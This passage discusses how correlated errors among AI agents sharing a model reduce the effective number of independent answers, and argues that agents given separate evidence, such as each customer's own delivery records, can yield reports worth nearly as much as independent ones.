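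Suppose 1,000 principals each ask their own agent about the same document. If the agents' errors had the 0.53 correlation that *SynthAVE* found within a family, their answers would count as about 1.9 independent ones. With the 0.34 correlation between families, they would count as about 2.9.

The principals can contribute much more if each has its own evidence. In Bara's experiment, the same model read all 16 separate memos, and the program that treated its reports as independent did as well as the one that had information about their sources. If 16 customers of a supplier each give an agent their own delivery records, the agents' reports may therefore be worth nearly as much as 16 independent ones, even if all the agents run the same model. The reports may be worth little more than one if the customers all give their agents the same news article about the supplier.
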